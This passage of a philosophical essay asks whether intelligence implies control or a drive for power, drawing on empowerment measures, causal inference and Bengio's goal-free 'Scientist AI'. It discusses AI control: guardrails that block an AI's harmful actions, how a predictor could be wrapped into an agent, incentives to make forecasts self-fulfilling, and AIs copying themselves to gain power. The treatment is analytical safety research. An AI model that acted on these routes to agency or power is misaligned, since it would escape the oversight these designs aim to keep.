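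The two measures differ because empowerment has an extra term. It can be written as the uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty that would remain if we knew what the agent did. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes these as two requirements, variety and controllability. With the die, both terms are 1.58 bits, so empowerment is zero. Path entropy has only the first term, so it doesn't depend on who or what determines the outcome.

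An agent that compared the rooms by path entropy would still go left, into the hall with the die. One that compared them by empowerment would have no preference, because it would control nothing in either room.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found something similar in a simulation. Their agents lived in four rooms with food in the corners. In one version, agents in one of the rooms moved at random, whatever they tried to do. The more weight agents gave to unpredictable results, the more strongly they were drawn to this room. Agents that looked further ahead spent less time there, because they couldn't count on reaching food from it.

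Wissner-Gross and Freer could reply that in their simulations the random pushes act only on the parts that stand for the agent, so the pushes can represent actions the agent might take, and variety is a reasonable substitute for control. This reply works for a lone cart on a track, but most environments contain randomness that has nothing to do with the agent. A driver whose car starts to skid on ice could end up in many more places than before because she has lost control of it.

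Wissner-Gross speaks of taking control of the future, but his formula doesn't reward control. So even if intelligence did come from a push towards high path entropy, it wouldn't follow that intelligent beings seek power. Tiomkin and colleagues describe a corrected version that counts only the future variety that depends on the agent's next action. That version is a form of empowerment, so it shares empowerment's weaknesses.

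Agents with these different motives also behave differently. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, an agent that sought variety in its own actions kept travelling between two uncertain food sources, while an empowerment agent mostly stayed near one of them. An active-inference agent behaved much like the empowerment agent, which gives some support to the link Hayashi and Takahashi draw between empowerment and active inference.

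### Hitting a small target

A person who tends a fire through the night makes the future of her room less varied, because the temperature could drift much more widely without her. By the standard of path entropy, she has made things worse. Most purposeful action also narrows the range of possible futures, because reaching a goal rules out the futures in which one misses it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes a measure of what he and Soares later called steering. We rank the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and find the fraction, p, that are at least as good as the one that happened. Optimisation power is log₂(1/p) bits, so a smaller fraction means more optimisation power.

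Suppose the four exits are equally likely without an agent, and an agent prefers them in the order B, A, C, D. Leaving by B gives log₂ 4, or 2 bits, because only one outcome in four is at least as good. Leaving by A gives 1 bit, because two outcomes in four are at least as good. C gives about 0.42 bits and D gives none.

The agent that always leaves by B had a Legg-Hutter score of only 1/4, because it ignored the notice about which exit would be rewarded. Optimisation power gives it full marks if its goal is to leave by B. This measure uses the agent's own goals, which avoids the marathon runner's problem but requires knowing what those goals are. An observer who picks the goals afterwards can credit anything with great skill. For example, if a pebble comes to rest in one of a million equally likely places and the observer then calls that place its goal, the pebble has hit a target worth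 about 20 bits.

The number also depends on what would have happened without the agent. If the comparison is with an agent that picks doors at random, the probability of leaving is 1/2 through D and 1/6 through B. An agent that aims for B and reaches it then scores about 2.58 bits, while one that aims for D and reaches it scores 1 bit. A tester needs repeated trials because a single success could be luck, and an agent that leaves through B by accident scores as many bits as one that planned the route.

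A thermostat does well on this measure. If a room's temperature would otherwise be equally likely to fall in any of sixteen one-degree bands, a thermostat that keeps it in the chosen band scores 4 bits, twice as many as a person who finds the right exit out of four. But in another essay from 2008, Yudkowsky defines intelligence as *efficient cross-domain* optimisation, which means hitting small targets in many different fields without using too many resources. A thermostat isn't intelligent by this definition because it can only do one thing. As in the Legg-Hutter score, minds differ from simple devices mainly in the range of tasks they can do well.

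### Coming back after a disturbance

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), the AI safety researcher Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from any starting point in a much larger set, and still does so when something disturbs it on the way. For example, we could test whether a pebble's position is a target state by moving the pebble and seeing whether it goes back.

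A building site with its workers is an optimising system. If a storm knocks down a wall, the workers put it up again, and the site still ends up as a finished house. A capped bottle of water is not an optimising system, although the cap keeps the water in, because if someone spills the water, nothing returns it to the bottle.

Flint applies the definition to the whole system, workers and bricks together, so he doesn't have to say where the agent stops and its environment begins. That boundary caused trouble for AIXI. In the four-exit example, the system consists of the building and the agent. If the agent wants to reach B and somebody turns it round in the hall, it turns back and leaves by B. If somebody pushes it through the right-hand door, it can't get back. The system is therefore an optimising system only with respect to disturbances in the first room and the hall.

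A room with a thermostat and a heater meets this definition because it warms up again after someone opens a window. A ball in a bowl also meets it, though it has no parts that measure or decide anything. Flint set out to define optimisation rather than intelligence, so this isn't a mistake, but it means the definition can't distinguish minds from other optimising systems.

He does describe another property that helps, which is whether a very small change could give the system a different target. We would have to reshape the bowl to make the ball settle somewhere else, but we can give the thermostat a new target by turning a dial. In this respect the thermostat is more like a person than a ball, but its dial only sets temperatures. A single sentence can redirect a person to fetch milk, learn Portuguese or find out why the car won't start.

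On both Yudkowsky's and Flint's accounts, a system can't score well without affecting something, so both fit the capacity claim. Neither supports the drive claim, because the target can be anything. For example, an electric kettle brings water to the boil from any starting temperature and then switches itself off, after which it has no influence over the water.

### Knowledge and what it makes possible

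In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that every physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. He reasons that if no law forbade a transformation but people could never bring it about, whatever they knew, its absence would be a testable regularity of nature, and therefore a law.

If this is right, what people can do depends in the long run on what they know. Nobody could turn sand into computer chips a thousand years ago, although the sand and the laws of physics were the same. Making chips also takes factories, energy and time, but Deutsch would say that people can obtain those too if they know how, since the materials are there. That is plausible for a civilisation that has centuries to do it, but much less so for a single person or a program on an isolated machine, either of which may have the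 necessary knowledge but no means of using it.

Deutsch's view supports the capacity claim more directly than any formula does, because it explains why understanding should bring the ability to change things when the means are available. It gives a reason to seek knowledge, but it doesn't imply that anyone who has it will want to use it to gain power.

It also gives the clearest answer about the thermostat. For Deutsch, a thermostat contains knowledge because its design reflects facts about metals and heat. A bird's wing, whose design comes from natural selection, contains knowledge too. Neither can create new explanations, which is the ability he thinks distinguishes people and any artificial general intelligence. If a room never gets warm, a thermostat will keep calling for heat long after a person would have wondered whether the boiler is broken.

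A drawback of Deutsch's view is that explanations are harder to count than open futures. It has no equivalent of bits, so it can't rank two systems that both explain things to some extent. The test that separates the person from the thermostat is whether a system can work out what is going on. This is a test of understanding, and control is only a consequence of passing it.

### The measures side by side

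The table below applies the four numerical measures to the building, first with the agent choosing its exit and then with the die choosing for anyone who enters the hall. The Legg-Hutter score uses the same four tasks as before. For optimisation power, the agent wants B and is indifferent between the other three exits, which are all equally likely without the agent.

| Measure | What it rewards | Agent chooses the exit | Die chooses the exit from the hall |
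|---|---|---|---|
| Legg-Hutter score | Leaving by whichever exit pays | Best possible score is 1 | Best possible score is 1/2 |
| Empowerment | Being where the agent's choices can lead to many different exits | Hall 1.58 bits, right-hand room 0 | Hall 0 bits, right-hand room 0 |
| Path entropy | Being where many exits are still possible, whatever decides between them | Hall 1.58 bits, right-hand room 0 | Hall 1.58 bits, right-hand room 0 |
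| Optimisation power | Ending up at the exit the agent wants | 2 bits for reaching B | 2 bits if the die picks B, and 2/3 of a bit on average |

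## Can a mind understand the world without acting on it?

Deutsch holds that control follows from understanding. Understanding might also depend on control, because a mind that could only watch might never find out how anything works. If so, even an intelligence that only wanted to understand the world would need some control over its environment.

The best argument for this goes as follows:

1. Understanding the world includes being able to predict it well.
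2. Good prediction requires knowledge of what causes what.
3. Knowledge of causes comes from experiments.
4. Experiments take planning and action, which are forms of control.
5. So understanding the world requires control over some of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who define intelligence as prediction and steering, argue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that prediction can require steering. Predicting the physical world sometimes requires new theories of physics, which require experiments. While building her apparatus, a physicist may find that she needs stronger magnets and has to change her plans. They add that steering starts before any experiment, because choosing what to think about, and in what order, already takes strategy. They therefore doubt that anyone could build a trustworthy superintelligence that only predicts.

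### Seeing and doing

A forecaster can do well for years by knowing only that rain tends to follow a falling barometer. Her method fails if a child pushes the needle down, unless she also knows that the needle doesn't cause the rain. Good prediction therefore requires knowledge of causes only where somebody might interfere or circumstances might change. Understanding requires more than good prediction, since someone who expected to bring on rain by pushing the needle wouldn't understand barometers, however good her forecasts were.

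The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished three levels of causal question, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues call seeing, doing and imagining in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020). Seeing concerns what we can infer from one observation about another, doing concerns what would happen if we changed something, and imagining concerns what would have happened if things had gone differently.

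They illustrate the difference with an invented drug. A quarter of the population has a natural resistance to a disease, and most of these people also have high blood pressure. Doctors usually give the drug only to patients with high blood pressure. Among patients who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't, so the drug looks effective. But if doctors gave it to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would. The drug helps resistant people and kills the others. It looks effective because most of the people who get it are resistant.

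The same thing can happen in the four-exit example. Suppose a camera records hundreds of visitors, the notice in the start room is always right, and every visitor leaves by the exit that pays. Someone who only watches the recordings can't tell whether the visitors read the notice or get a tip by phone, because both explanations fit every recording. A single false notice would show which explanation is right.

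Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this problem is general. According to their causal hierarchy theorem, complete knowledge of the probabilities at one level is almost never enough to answer every question at the next. Here "almost never" means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

Observation alone never determines what would happen if we acted. Whenever the things we observe depend on one another, the same observations also fit a model in which one hidden factor sets them all and none of them affects any other. In a film, for example, a ball hits a window and the glass breaks, but the projector produces both images, and covering the ball with a hand would leave the glass just as broken. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) reach a similar conclusion by a different mathematical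 route. They show that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, a technical term for a negligibly small set.

Bareinboim and colleagues explicitly warn against reading this result as a general proof that spectators can't learn about causes. Observations can often settle causal questions, but only when combined with assumptions. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise describe the whole field as needing assumptions beyond those for finding associations.

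In the drug example, a single assumption is enough. Suppose we know that doctors decide by blood pressure and otherwise by chance. We can then compare treated and untreated patients who have the same blood pressure:

| Blood pressure | Share of population | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| Normal | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |
| Weighted average | | 25% | 40% |

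The averages match what an experiment would have found, although nobody has run one. The assumption behind this may come from earlier experiments or from asking the doctors.

The theorem also applies one level up, where it limits experimenters too, so it is awkward support for the argument from experiment. In the invented population, only about 2% of the patients who died without the drug would have survived with it. No experiment can measure that figure directly, because nobody can go back and give those patients the drug. Experimenters therefore need assumptions too. If needing assumptions prevented a spectator from understanding the world, it would also prevent an experimenter from understanding why a particular patient died.

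### Other people's experiments

Even when answering a question requires an experiment, someone else may already have done it. A medical student who reads the report of a drug trial learns what the drug does without treating anybody. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues point out that experimental results are still experimental evidence for someone who only reads them. Language models' training text contains many such records, from scientific papers to people's accounts of how they fixed a bug.

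Lampinen and colleagues tested how much an agent can learn from records alone. They generated systems of five variables, with a new pattern of causes each time. An expert program changed each variable in turn to see the effects, then used what it found to raise one chosen variable as high as possible. The learning agent never acted on a system during training and only learned to imitate the expert's recorded actions.

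In every training record, the variable D had no effect on the variable E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then gave the agent new systems in which D was the strongest influence on E, and let it act. The agent experimented, discovered the link and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy significantly better than they matched any of four cruder methods that could also have earned some reward, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations.

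In another version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent learned to experiment only on those five, even when that combination had never appeared in its training.

Researchers tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text, on a task with objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. One of these features determined which object earned a reward, but the model wasn't told which. It was first given four worked examples in which the answer was always one of the same two features. The model could then run experiments and find that the third feature was responsible, but only when the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

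These were small systems without feedback loops, and Lampinen and colleagues expected active training to work better in general. Developers have since trained leading language models by trial and error on long tasks with tools, so these models' success no longer shows what passive learning can achieve alone.

A follow-up test also showed that the agents couldn't learn the causes in a new system just by watching it. They had passively learned how to experiment, and they had to run experiments themselves to learn anything the records didn't cover.

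Somebody has to act to discover many causal facts, but other people can then understand them without acting themselves. A sailor, for example, can read a chart of a coast she has never surveyed. The argument from experiment shows at most how a society gains much of its knowledge, and does little to establish what each mind in that society must be able to do.

A defender could answer that a superhuman predictor would soon learn all it could from existing records. To learn anything new about physics, it would have to order equipment, such as magnets, and run its own experiments. The reviewer of the book in Reason replies that this shows only that a system without experiments can't make certain predictions. A weather model that can run experiments will be more accurate than one that can't, the reviewer says, but that doesn't mean it can control the weather.

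The reply succeeds against the claim that understanding is impossible without control, because a mind can understand a great deal and still have gaps. The weather comparison is less convincing, because Yudkowsky and Soares's argument only requires the model to control the balloons and instruments it would use to study the weather, not the weather itself. They can also still argue that if the best predictors are those that can experiment, companies that want the best predictions have a reason to let their systems act.

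### Steering one's own thoughts

The claim that choosing what to think about is already steering doesn't depend on laboratories. A mathematician who gives up on one approach and tries an easier case is controlling what she thinks next. Without that control, her mind would wander and she would rarely prove anything. Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that difficult thinking requires such control.

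A person can choose the next step in her reasoning with her eyes closed. Control over one's own thoughts is different from control over the environment, and a mind could have a great deal of control over its thoughts and almost none over its environment. If every choice of a next step counted as controlling the environment, a program that sorts a list of names would be controlling its environment whenever it selected two names to compare.

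Something further has to connect control over one's own thinking to control over the outside world. For example, a program with more computing power could follow more lines of thought, so it has a reason to acquire computers if its goal is better answers. But this reason belongs to the means claim. Alternatively, training a system to plan its reasoning well might also make it inclined to plan in the outside world. This worry is reasonable, but only evidence about trained systems could confirm it.

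### Kittens on a carousel

Some psychologists have argued that even seeing depends on acting. In a 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs on a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked, pulling the other round in a carriage, so both had roughly the same view but only one controlled it.

Held and Hein then placed the kittens on a visual cliff, a platform with a shallow drop on one side and what looks like a deep drop on the other. The kittens that had walked told the two sides apart, but their carried partners showed no sign of doing so.

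In 1970, Hein and colleagues tested whether being carried around had simply made the passive kittens slow to respond to anything they saw. They covered one eye at a time, so that each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while being carried. The same kitten handled the cliff successfully with the first eye and failed with the second, so a general slowness to respond would not explain the failure.

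Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that the carried kittens had paid less attention. They gave some passive kittens toy racing cars to watch, and these kittens did learn to tell the deep side from the shallow one. The kittens couldn't control the cars, but they could move their heads to follow them.

Experiments on people have had similarly mixed results. Held and his colleagues fitted adults with prisms that shifted their view sideways. People who walked around learned to correct for the shift, but people who were pushed in a wheelchair did not. Neither did people who steered the wheelchair themselves, which suggests that control in general isn't what matters. Held concluded that the movement had to match the skill being learned. Some other laboratories found that people could adapt without moving at all.

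The experiments are good evidence that moving helps animals learn to guide their movements by sight, but they don't show that understanding requires control. The cliff test measures where a kitten puts its feet, so a kitten might see the drop and still fail. And even if an animal can acquire a skill only by moving, it may keep that skill after it can no longer move, just as a sailor who becomes paralysed still knows how wind and water behave.

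### What a capable agent has to know

It is easier to show that control requires understanding than the reverse. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that many people summarise as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens, Abel and colleagues argue in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the theorem shows only that, under its assumptions, a good regulator responds to each state in a fixed way. A device that did the same thing in every state would also meet that description.

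Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result. Their agent acts in a world with a finite number of states. It can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The four-exit building doesn't qualify, because there is no way back. The agent receives goals with several steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then press the switch, then reach the door", or a choice between two such sequences. For every goal of up to *n* steps, its chance of success only has to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

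They show that anyone who can put goals to such an agent and watch its choices can work out an approximate model of its world. If *P* is the true probability that some action leads from one state to another, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

Suppose *P* is 1/2 and the agent achieves at least 80% of the best possible success rate, so δ is 0.2. If the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, the estimate of *P* is still very rough, with an error of at most 0.25. If it can handle goals of 1,001 steps, the error is at most 0.025. An agent that is good at long tasks must therefore have learned accurate information about how its world works, whatever its training or design.

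The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a gate. We ask an agent to pull it a hundred times and achieve one of two outcomes, either that the gate opens at most thirty times or that it opens more than thirty times. The agent must commit to one outcome with its first move. A capable agent will choose the more likely one, so we can estimate how often the lever works by varying the threshold of thirty and seeing where the agent's choice changes.

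Agents that only need to get the next step right are an exception. Richens and colleagues construct one that chooses perfectly, even though you can't infer anything about the probabilities from its choices.

The researchers also tested the method on agents that break the theorem's assumptions. They trained these agents on records of random behaviour in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, yet the method still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate expected from the theorem.

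The theorem covers only agents that can see the full state of their world. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the claim to agents with only a partial view.

An agent may contain a world model in this sense without understanding the world. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many things, and that even a bare policy can count as containing one. Richens and colleagues say that the agent's policy contains the information, but they do not say whether the agent uses it to plan or in what sense the agent knows it.

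Some causal knowledge may also be missing. Suppose pulling a lever lights a lamp and rings a bell at the same moment. An agent can learn to produce both without knowing whether the lamp's circuit rings the bell. It would need to know this to predict whether the bell would still ring if someone removed the lamp.

The theorem shows that an agent that can achieve many goals has a model of its world. It doesn't follow that anything with such a model can achieve goals, so the theorem doesn't establish that understanding requires control. For example, a file that took no actions could still be a perfect model of the lever world if it listed every probability in it.

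Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate model of the world is enough to work out a good policy for any well-defined goal, without further experience. To use the model for control, someone needs to add only a goal, a method of planning and a way to act. Control is therefore relatively easy to add to understanding, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to keep them separate.

### A scientist without goals

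For safety reasons, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to separate understanding from action in AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. One part would generate theories about what causes the available observations and judge how probable each theory is. Another would use those theories to answer questions, giving its answers as probabilities.

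Bengio and colleagues think that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and it could act only by giving answers. The Reason reviewer similarly says that steering takes feedback, memory, actuators and persistent goals as well as prediction.

Bengio and colleagues define a goal as a preference for one outcome over another that the evidence doesn't dictate. A program trained to give accurate probabilities that a photograph shows a cat or a dog has no goal in this sense, but it would have one if its developers counted mistakes about cats double. Scientist AI would have no room for such a preference, because each question would have one correct probability given its theories and the data. Its training would change only its internal settings and would never reward it for an effect on the world.

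This design answers the argument from experiment because the system would help choose experiments and people could carry them out. In the building, suppose the system gives equal probability to the theory that visitors read the notice and the theory that they get a tip by phone. If the notice is true, both theories predict the same exit, so watching another ordinary visitor yields 0 bits of information about which theory is right. If the notice is false, they predict different exits, so the result yields 1 bit. A program can make this comparison without having a goal for where visitors go, and a person can put up the false notice.

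The proposal is still a research plan. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues intend to adapt an existing language model into a guardrail, which would estimate how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high. They would train the long-term version from scratch because they don't trust what current models have learned from imitating people and maximising rewards. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to pursue the plan.

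Its guarantee of a single correct answer holds only if training is perfect. Real neural networks approximate that answer, and Bengio and colleagues accept that they will have to deal with the resulting errors.

A harder problem is that an answer can change what it describes. Suppose a widely trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, so depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails. If the system had forecast that the bank would survive, they would have left their money there and the bank would have survived. Either forecast would have been correct, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system gives, even though the forecast determines whether the bank fails. A system optimized for long-term accuracy would even have an incentive to make the world more predictable.

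Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen in a world where it didn't exist or where its answers had no effect. The system then doesn't have to choose between self-fulfilling forecasts. But its answer describes an imaginary world, which may resemble the real one less as more people rely on the forecast.

The most direct objection is that anyone could write a short program that turns such a system into an agent. The program would ask the system what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues concede this and propose using a second copy of Scientist AI to screen questions and answers for danger. They add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international agreements.

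The objection is strong as a warning about safety. A company with an excellent predictor would be under pressure to connect it to a system that can act, and the predictor's lack of goals would then offer little protection.

Using a short program to turn a predictor into an agent doesn't show that understanding includes control. The program supplies a goal and a way to act, but the predictor understands no more than it did when it only answered questions. Although the combined system is an agent, the predictor within it needn't have goals of its own.

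The ease of the conversion does lend some support to the capacity claim. A system that could guide its user to almost any goal already has the hardest part of the ability to control, in Vihvelin's narrow sense, even if no one ever connects it.

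## Cases that separate intelligence from control

Nobody has built a Scientist AI yet, but in many real cases intelligence and control seem to occur separately. These cases include things with little or no intelligence that change the world a great deal, and intelligent beings that change almost nothing.

### Control without much intelligence

Cyanobacteria, single-celled organisms that live on sunlight and water, have changed the planet more than any human being has. More than two billion years ago, they began to fill the air with oxygen, a waste product that was probably poisonous to many of the microbes alive at the time and later made animals possible.

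Cyanobacteria have had a huge effect on the world by releasing oxygen, but they aren't intelligent, so intelligence isn't simply the size of a being's effect on the world. This is consistent with all four claims. The capacity claim, for example, is that anything intelligent can control outcomes if it has the means. Unintelligent things might be able to do so too. The bacteria also aren't a clear case of control, because they don't choose whether to release oxygen.

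A thermostat comes closer to having control, because the room's temperature depends on when it switches the heater on. The philosopher Luciano Floridi treats agency as a matter of degree, and *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) uses his scale to credit a thermostat with minimal agency, since it only reacts. If switching counts as choosing, then control doesn't require intelligence, which is part of the correlation claim. Someone who disagrees could deny that a thermostat chooses anything, or could credit it with very slight intelligence.

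Floridi thinks language models are a much larger example of agency without intelligence. In 2004, he and Jeff Sanders proposed three conditions for an artificial agent, which *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) summarises. An agent must affect its surroundings and respond to them, work without direct outside control, and learn from past interactions. An ordinary thermostat fails the third condition, as does a sea wave, which changes the beach but can't learn. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), Floridi writes that "we have liberated agency from intelligence", and argues that language models can learn to act more successfully without understanding anything.

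As part of his evidence, Floridi asked a January 2023 version of ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, and it failed to work out that the answer is Laura. Later models handle such questions easily. A wrong answer is also a failure both to understand and to act successfully, so it can't show that a system has one ability without the other. As models stop making these mistakes, they come closer to the success Floridi describes, but he loses his most visible evidence that they don't understand.

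His other reason is that language models process the form of a text statistically, without dealing with its meaning. Someone who defines intelligence as achieving goals would reply that a system that learns and succeeds in many fields is intelligent, however it works inside. Floridi has kept his position. In a later lecture, announced in Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, he proposed asking what kind of agents these systems are instead of whether they really think. Even if he is right, he has refuted only the idea that successful action requires intelligence. The capacity claim is the converse, that intelligence requires the capacity for successful action.

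### Intelligence without much control

In locked-in syndrome, damage to the brainstem, usually from a stroke, leaves a person awake and able to think but unable to move anything except, in most cases, the eyes. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, wrote a memoir in this condition. An assistant recited the alphabet, and he blinked when she reached the letter he wanted.

Bauby's stroke took away nearly all his control but not his intelligence, so intelligence can't be the same thing as the control a person actually has. A defender of the capacity claim can answer that he kept the capacity for control and lacked only the means to use it. Once someone gave him a way to pick letters, he dictated a book.

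Dolphins are a harder case. They learn quickly and hunt in coordinated groups, and some in Western Australia wear sponges on their snouts while they search the seabed for food. Yet they have changed the sea very little. Someone who thinks intelligence requires control can point out that dolphins have no hands and can't light a fire under water, but nobody knows what a dolphin with hands would do. If it built nothing, they might say that dolphins were never very intelligent. That could be true, but showing it would take a test of intelligence that doesn't rely on control. If intelligence and control are only correlated, dolphins can be an exception.

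The mathematician with the notebook lacks only the means of control, so her case is more informative about the drive claim. A real mathematician, Grigori Perelman, proved the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about a century old, and in 2010 turned down the million-dollar prize for it. He seems to be a highly intelligent person with little tendency to gain power. A defender of the drive claim could answer that he was protecting a different kind of power, the freedom to spend his time as he liked. That may be true of Perelman, but if every refusal of power counts as a way of keeping power, no behaviour could refute the claim.

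The cases of Bauby, the dolphins and the mathematician are all consistent with the capacity claim, but a thought experiment in the philosopher Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) might refute it. Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the weather. They have beliefs and desires about it, but they can't act and aren't even disposed to act. If this description is coherent, the drive claim is false, because a being with no tendency to act has no tendency to act for the sake of power.

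Whether the Watchers refute the capacity claim depends on what counts as "the means". Arms and legs wouldn't help them, because nothing in them connects wanting something to moving. If the means include that connection, the Watchers could probably control things once they had the means, but so could almost anything that understands its surroundings, so the capacity claim would be true but not very informative. If the means don't include it, the Watchers are a counterexample, and a defender of the claim can only deny that they are possible, by arguing that a creature with no disposition to do anything can't really want sun rather than rain. Philosophers disagree about whether such a creature can have wants.

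### Was Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived?

Patel's argument of May 2026 began with a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had basically defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition nobody had ever been more intelligent than Stalin. In *Stephen Kotkin — How Stalin became the most powerful dictator in history*, Patel describes Stalin as having the power of life and death over everyone across eleven time zones.

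Few people would accept that conclusion, so Patel considers a narrower definition, something like skill with abstract concepts and mentally rotating shapes. The most powerful people are not the most intelligent by that definition either. He suggests that extreme power may be more closely related to height than to this kind of intelligence. In his view, power comes mostly from the authority and trust needed to get many people to work together. Games like Go and Diplomacy are misleading because they were designed to reward strategic reasoning. His example of ability without power is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty.

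In a comment on Patel's post, Lucas Klein asked whether Trump would be better at achieving his goals with ten more IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. He argued that intelligence can contribute a lot to power even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, because charisma, appetite for power and willingness to take risks also matter.

A calculation supports him. Suppose power and intelligence both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.7, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That would be very strong for two human traits. Someone whose power is five standard deviations above average, about one person in 3.5 million, would on average have intelligence 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. (A standard deviation measures spread and equals 15 points on most IQ scales.) In a city of 3.5 million, about 800 people would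 be more intelligent than that. Real power may not follow a bell curve, but when several traits contribute to a result, the person with the most extreme result is still rarely the most extreme in any one of them.

Another reader, Deepika Yadav, objected that Patel treats intelligence as mainly abstract, scientific or technical ability, while power often depends on a wider set of abilities. If intelligence also includes reading people and judging whom to trust, Stalin may have been very intelligent, though this wouldn't make him the most intelligent. Trevithick's case also looks different, since he had much more control over steam and iron than the politicians of his day, but much less over money.

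Patel also argues that intelligence benefits groups more than individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that IQ correlates only modestly with individual income but strongly with national outcomes. This fits the idea that clever people make each other more productive, but rich countries also have better schools and healthier children, which raise test scores. The correlation alone doesn't show how large each effect is.

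Patel therefore predicts that automated firms will beat their competitors in ordinary commercial ways, not that a single AI will outthink everyone. Klein accepts that groups matter but doesn't find this reassuring, because one AI can copy itself and share its memories, so it is already a group. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that human projects need planners, workers and leaders, who are usually different people. An AI could in principle combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social sense and run as thousands of cooperating copies. These replies don't answer Patel's objection to the definition, but they give a reason to doubt that intelligence and power will remain as weakly linked in machines as they are in people.

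### Giving both minds the same job

Klein asks about a president with ten more IQ points but the same office. We can extend this into a general test by comparing minds that have the same position, resources and allies.

Suppose we give a dictator and a mathematician the same hundred goals, from ending a strike to checking a proof. Each tries every goal twice, once from the dictator's office, with its staff and army, and once from the mathematician's study. The success rates below are invented.

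| Who acts | From the office | From the study | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Mathematician | 54% | 24% | 39% |

Patel compares the dictator in his office, who succeeds 60% of the time, with the mathematician in her study, who succeeds 24% of the time. Most of that gap comes from the office, which raises the dictator's success rate by 50 points and the mathematician's by 30. When both have the same means, the dictator does better in the office (60% against 54%) and worse in the study (10% against 24%). If we compare them this way, defining intelligence as "ability to achieve goals" no longer implies that the dictator is more intelligent, and the phrase still has meaning. The Legg-Hutter score already compares agents this way, since it tests every agent in the same environments.

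The average depends on how much each position counts. If the office counts for 80% and the study for 20%, the dictator leads 50 to 48. Holding resources fixed removes the advantage of having an army, but someone still has to decide which situations matter.

A harder problem is that Stalin had to work his way to power. He was a cobbler's son who became general secretary of the Communist Party in 1922 and used the post to promote people who would be loyal to him. Some of his rise was luck, but a good deal was probably skill. If the comparison starts once both people hold the office, it leaves that skill out.

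The same thing happens in the four-exit example. From the first room, the agent that uses the notice scores 1, and the one that always goes left first scores 3/4. If we start both agents in the hall, both score 3/4, because they succeed unless the reward is at D. The agents differ only in how they choose their position, so a test that starts them in the same position can't detect the difference.

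We could start the comparison earlier, when both people are twenty and have the same money, schooling and friends. Any position they gained afterwards would then count as an achievement. Luck matters so much that a single life would prove little, so we would have to imagine many repetitions. We would also have to vary the society, because skill can't win someone a hereditary throne.

Of the traits Klein mentions, appetite for power is one of the easier ones to deal with, because we can remove differences in it by assigning both people the goal of reaching high office. Charisma is harder to classify because it includes both a fine voice, which is a piece of equipment like an army, and knowing what an audience wants to hear, which is a kind of understanding. If we held fixed everything that helps people gain a position, including their understanding of other people, we would remove part of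 the intelligence we wanted to measure.

So a fair comparison fixes what each mind has at the start and lets what it acquires later vary. The phrase "when given the means" is also less reassuring, because an agent that starts with very little may be able to acquire the other means it needs.

### Tools and the people who use them

Humans with brains much like ours lived for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone farmed, and for most of that time they had little control over their environment. Brain size can't explain why their descendants have power stations and antibiotics.

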